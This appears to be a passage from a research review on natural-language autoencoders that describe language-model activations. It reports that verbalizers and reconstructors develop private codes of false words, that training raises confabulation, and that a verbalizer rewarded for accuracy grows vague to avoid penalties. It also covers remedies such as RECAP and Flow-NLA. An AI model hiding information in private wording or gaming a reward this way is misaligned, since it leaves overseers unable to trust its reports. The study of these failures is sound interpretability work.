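The ordinary model's NLA scored 0.94 on this story although its explanation had only one true detail, which the reconstructor hardly used. The reconstructor instead used "market", "mirror" and "paint", which are all false. "Paint" can't even be a misreading of the activity, because the activation has no information about the activity. The verbalizer and reconstructor had come to use these words as a *private code*, false wording that carries information only between the two of them.

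Codes appeared in all five runs with ordinary training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto scored the same descriptions with an independent reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. On the details that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded, so the independent reconstructor wasn't simply worse at reading descriptions.

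Full-size NLAs may be less prone to this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French, and FVE fell only slightly. This is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but it doesn't rule out codes of the kind Dingeto found. If "market" stands for a forest, the French "marché" could stand for it equally well.

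Changing the listener is a better check, and Denamganaï tried this on two released NLAs. In the test, a reconstructor turned a description and several candidate accounts of a conversation into activations, and the account closest to the description was chosen. On descriptions from Qwen's NLA, the reconstructor from Gemma's NLA did no worse than Qwen's own. On descriptions from Gemma's NLA, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than the substitute when the accounts kept their original wording, which suggests some private conventions. Neither NLA's descriptions helped much in telling true accounts from close fakes, so private conventions can't be the main reason for that failure.

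### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's own remedy is to change the model under study instead of the NLA. The method, RECAP, adds simple linear predictors that read chosen facts from the model's activations during training:

$$\text{loss} = \mathcal L_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal L_{\text{predictors}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and $w$ sets how much the predictors count. The model learns to keep those facts in a form a linear probe can read. A related idea, training activations to match their own reconstructions, backfired because it erased from them whatever the reconstructor couldn't already recover.

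In the template stories, RECAP raised the ordinary loss by only 0.001 nats. New NLAs trained on the resulting models stated the chosen details correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs.

The results for Pythia-160M, which learns from real text, are more mixed. Dingeto chose 64 words and tested whether fresh probes could tell from an activation if a word had occurred recently. The probes ranked a case with the word above a case without it 97 to 99% of the time, compared with 77 to 80% for the control. The increase in loss was about 0.01 nats, too small to distinguish from zero, but with 512 words it was 0.14 to 0.20 nats. For the 64-word model, 44% of an NLA's claims that a word was present were true, compared with 6% for the control. The reconstructor still relied on many false words.

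The probes were much better than the NLA at conveying what the activations contained. They were also useful for checking the NLA's claims, ranking true ones above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the control. RECAP is therefore more useful for verifying descriptions than for making them true.

The method also requires developers to decide in advance which facts should be readable, and the benefit doesn't extend to others. The benefit fades quickly, too. After 250 steps of further training without the predictors, the probes had lost most of their advantage, although applying the predictors at every tenth step preserved much of it. A fact can also be readable without the model using it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behavior barely changed.

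### Changing what the verbalizer is rewarded for

Most developers can't retrain the model they want to explain, so changing the NLA's own training would be more practical. Lek and colleagues first measured the effects of the usual training, using a separate judge for each of three properties. To measure utility, one judge answers questions using only the description. To measure confabulation, another compares the description with the source text. The third checks only for bad writing, such as unfinished sentences and contradictions.

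They trained new NLAs for three open models and tracked these scores during training. Utility improved, but confabulation and writing defects increased. The correlation between FVE and an index of both faults ranged from 0.78 to 0.96 across the models. Any two measures that change steadily during training will correlate, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation. The increase does conflict with the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for their Claude NLAs, perhaps because the models and judges differ.

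The descriptions became more specific to their texts during training. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts with opposite answers to some question, as in "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge could only guess the answer without a description. When it was given the right text's description, the typical probability it gave to the correct answer rose over training from 60–67% to about 68–82%. The wrong text's description also became more misleading, which accounted for most of the increase in the gap between the judge's results with the right and wrong descriptions.

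Lek and colleagues argue that the usual reward overlooks some true information. Activations have length 1 here, and a description usually leaves several of them possible. If $\mu$ is the average of those possibilities, the smallest expected squared error that any single guess can achieve is

$$2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the expected error is 2. The description "horizontal", when true, rules out two of the four directions, but the verbalizer gets no credit for it because left and right also average to zero, which leaves the error at 2.

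Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description, and asks it to work out what noise was added. If the blurred copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" settles the matter. The reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise:

$$R(h,z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(h_\lambda, \lambda, z)\big\|^2\, d\lambda$$

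Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $h_\lambda$ is the blurred activation, $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda$ is the log signal-to-noise ratio. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" now scores about $\ln 2$, the value of halving the possibilities.

| Model and reward | Properties of the text guessed correctly | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
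|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, usual reward | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, usual reward | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, usual reward | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA confabulates less with almost no loss of utility, but most of its claims still lack support. The theory doesn't quite explain the improvement, because it shows why the new reward gives credit for more kinds of information but not why false claims should become rarer. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may still favor unsupported wording.

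Bazzani and Mossing rewarded truth directly. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, they added 50 in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description's accuracy by comparing the description with the text and with likely continuations. The claims became substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was that the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

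When Bazzani and Mossing instead scored accuracy throughout training, the verbalizer avoided mistakes by becoming vague. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the supervised one mentioned an academic event in a "likely university setting". Grice described this conflict between saying enough and saying only what one has evidence for. The judge also ignores claims about the model's inner state, because it cannot check them.

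### Claims that the text can't settle

NLAs would be more valuable for claims about the model's processing than for claims about the text, which readers can check themselves, but the evidence on processing is discouraging. Denamganaï had two models answer multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran them again without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. This could be predicted from the activation with a linear probe, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could infer little about whether it had caused the answer.

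Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, with 438 wrong answers that a misleading hint had caused and 438 that the model would have given anyway. After the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became no more useful for telling the two kinds of answer apart, and none of the changes to the NLA helped. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a finding that NLAs, like several other tools that read activations, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behavior. Denamganaï's probe suggests that the information is sometimes there and the description leaves it out.

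Šekrst and Geld propose an easy way to test a characterizing clause with the NLA itself. An auditor changes the clause and reconstructs an activation from each version. If replacing "softening bad news" with "guessing the reader's social class" doesn't affect the reconstruction, the reconstruction score doesn't support the clause, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and see whether the model delivers bad news differently. Šekrst and Geld also want developers to publish the confabulation rate for claims that people can check, as a minimum estimate of the rate for claims that they can't.

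Dingeto's results are a reason to repeat the comparison with an independent reconstructor before changing the model's activations. In the story about Mia, reversing "market" lowers the score with the verbalizer's own reconstructor, and a test with an independent one can show whether the word means anything outside that pair. But agreement between reconstructors doesn't make a claim true, since "concrete" might score well with many of them as a description of yellowish grass. Someone still has to check the claim against the text or a probe.

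The relevant evidence for a claim about what an activation *does* is how the model behaves when the activation changes. Adding content can change the behavior by itself, so it is more telling to remove the supposed content, as researchers did with the "Texas" feature, and check whether the behavior disappears.
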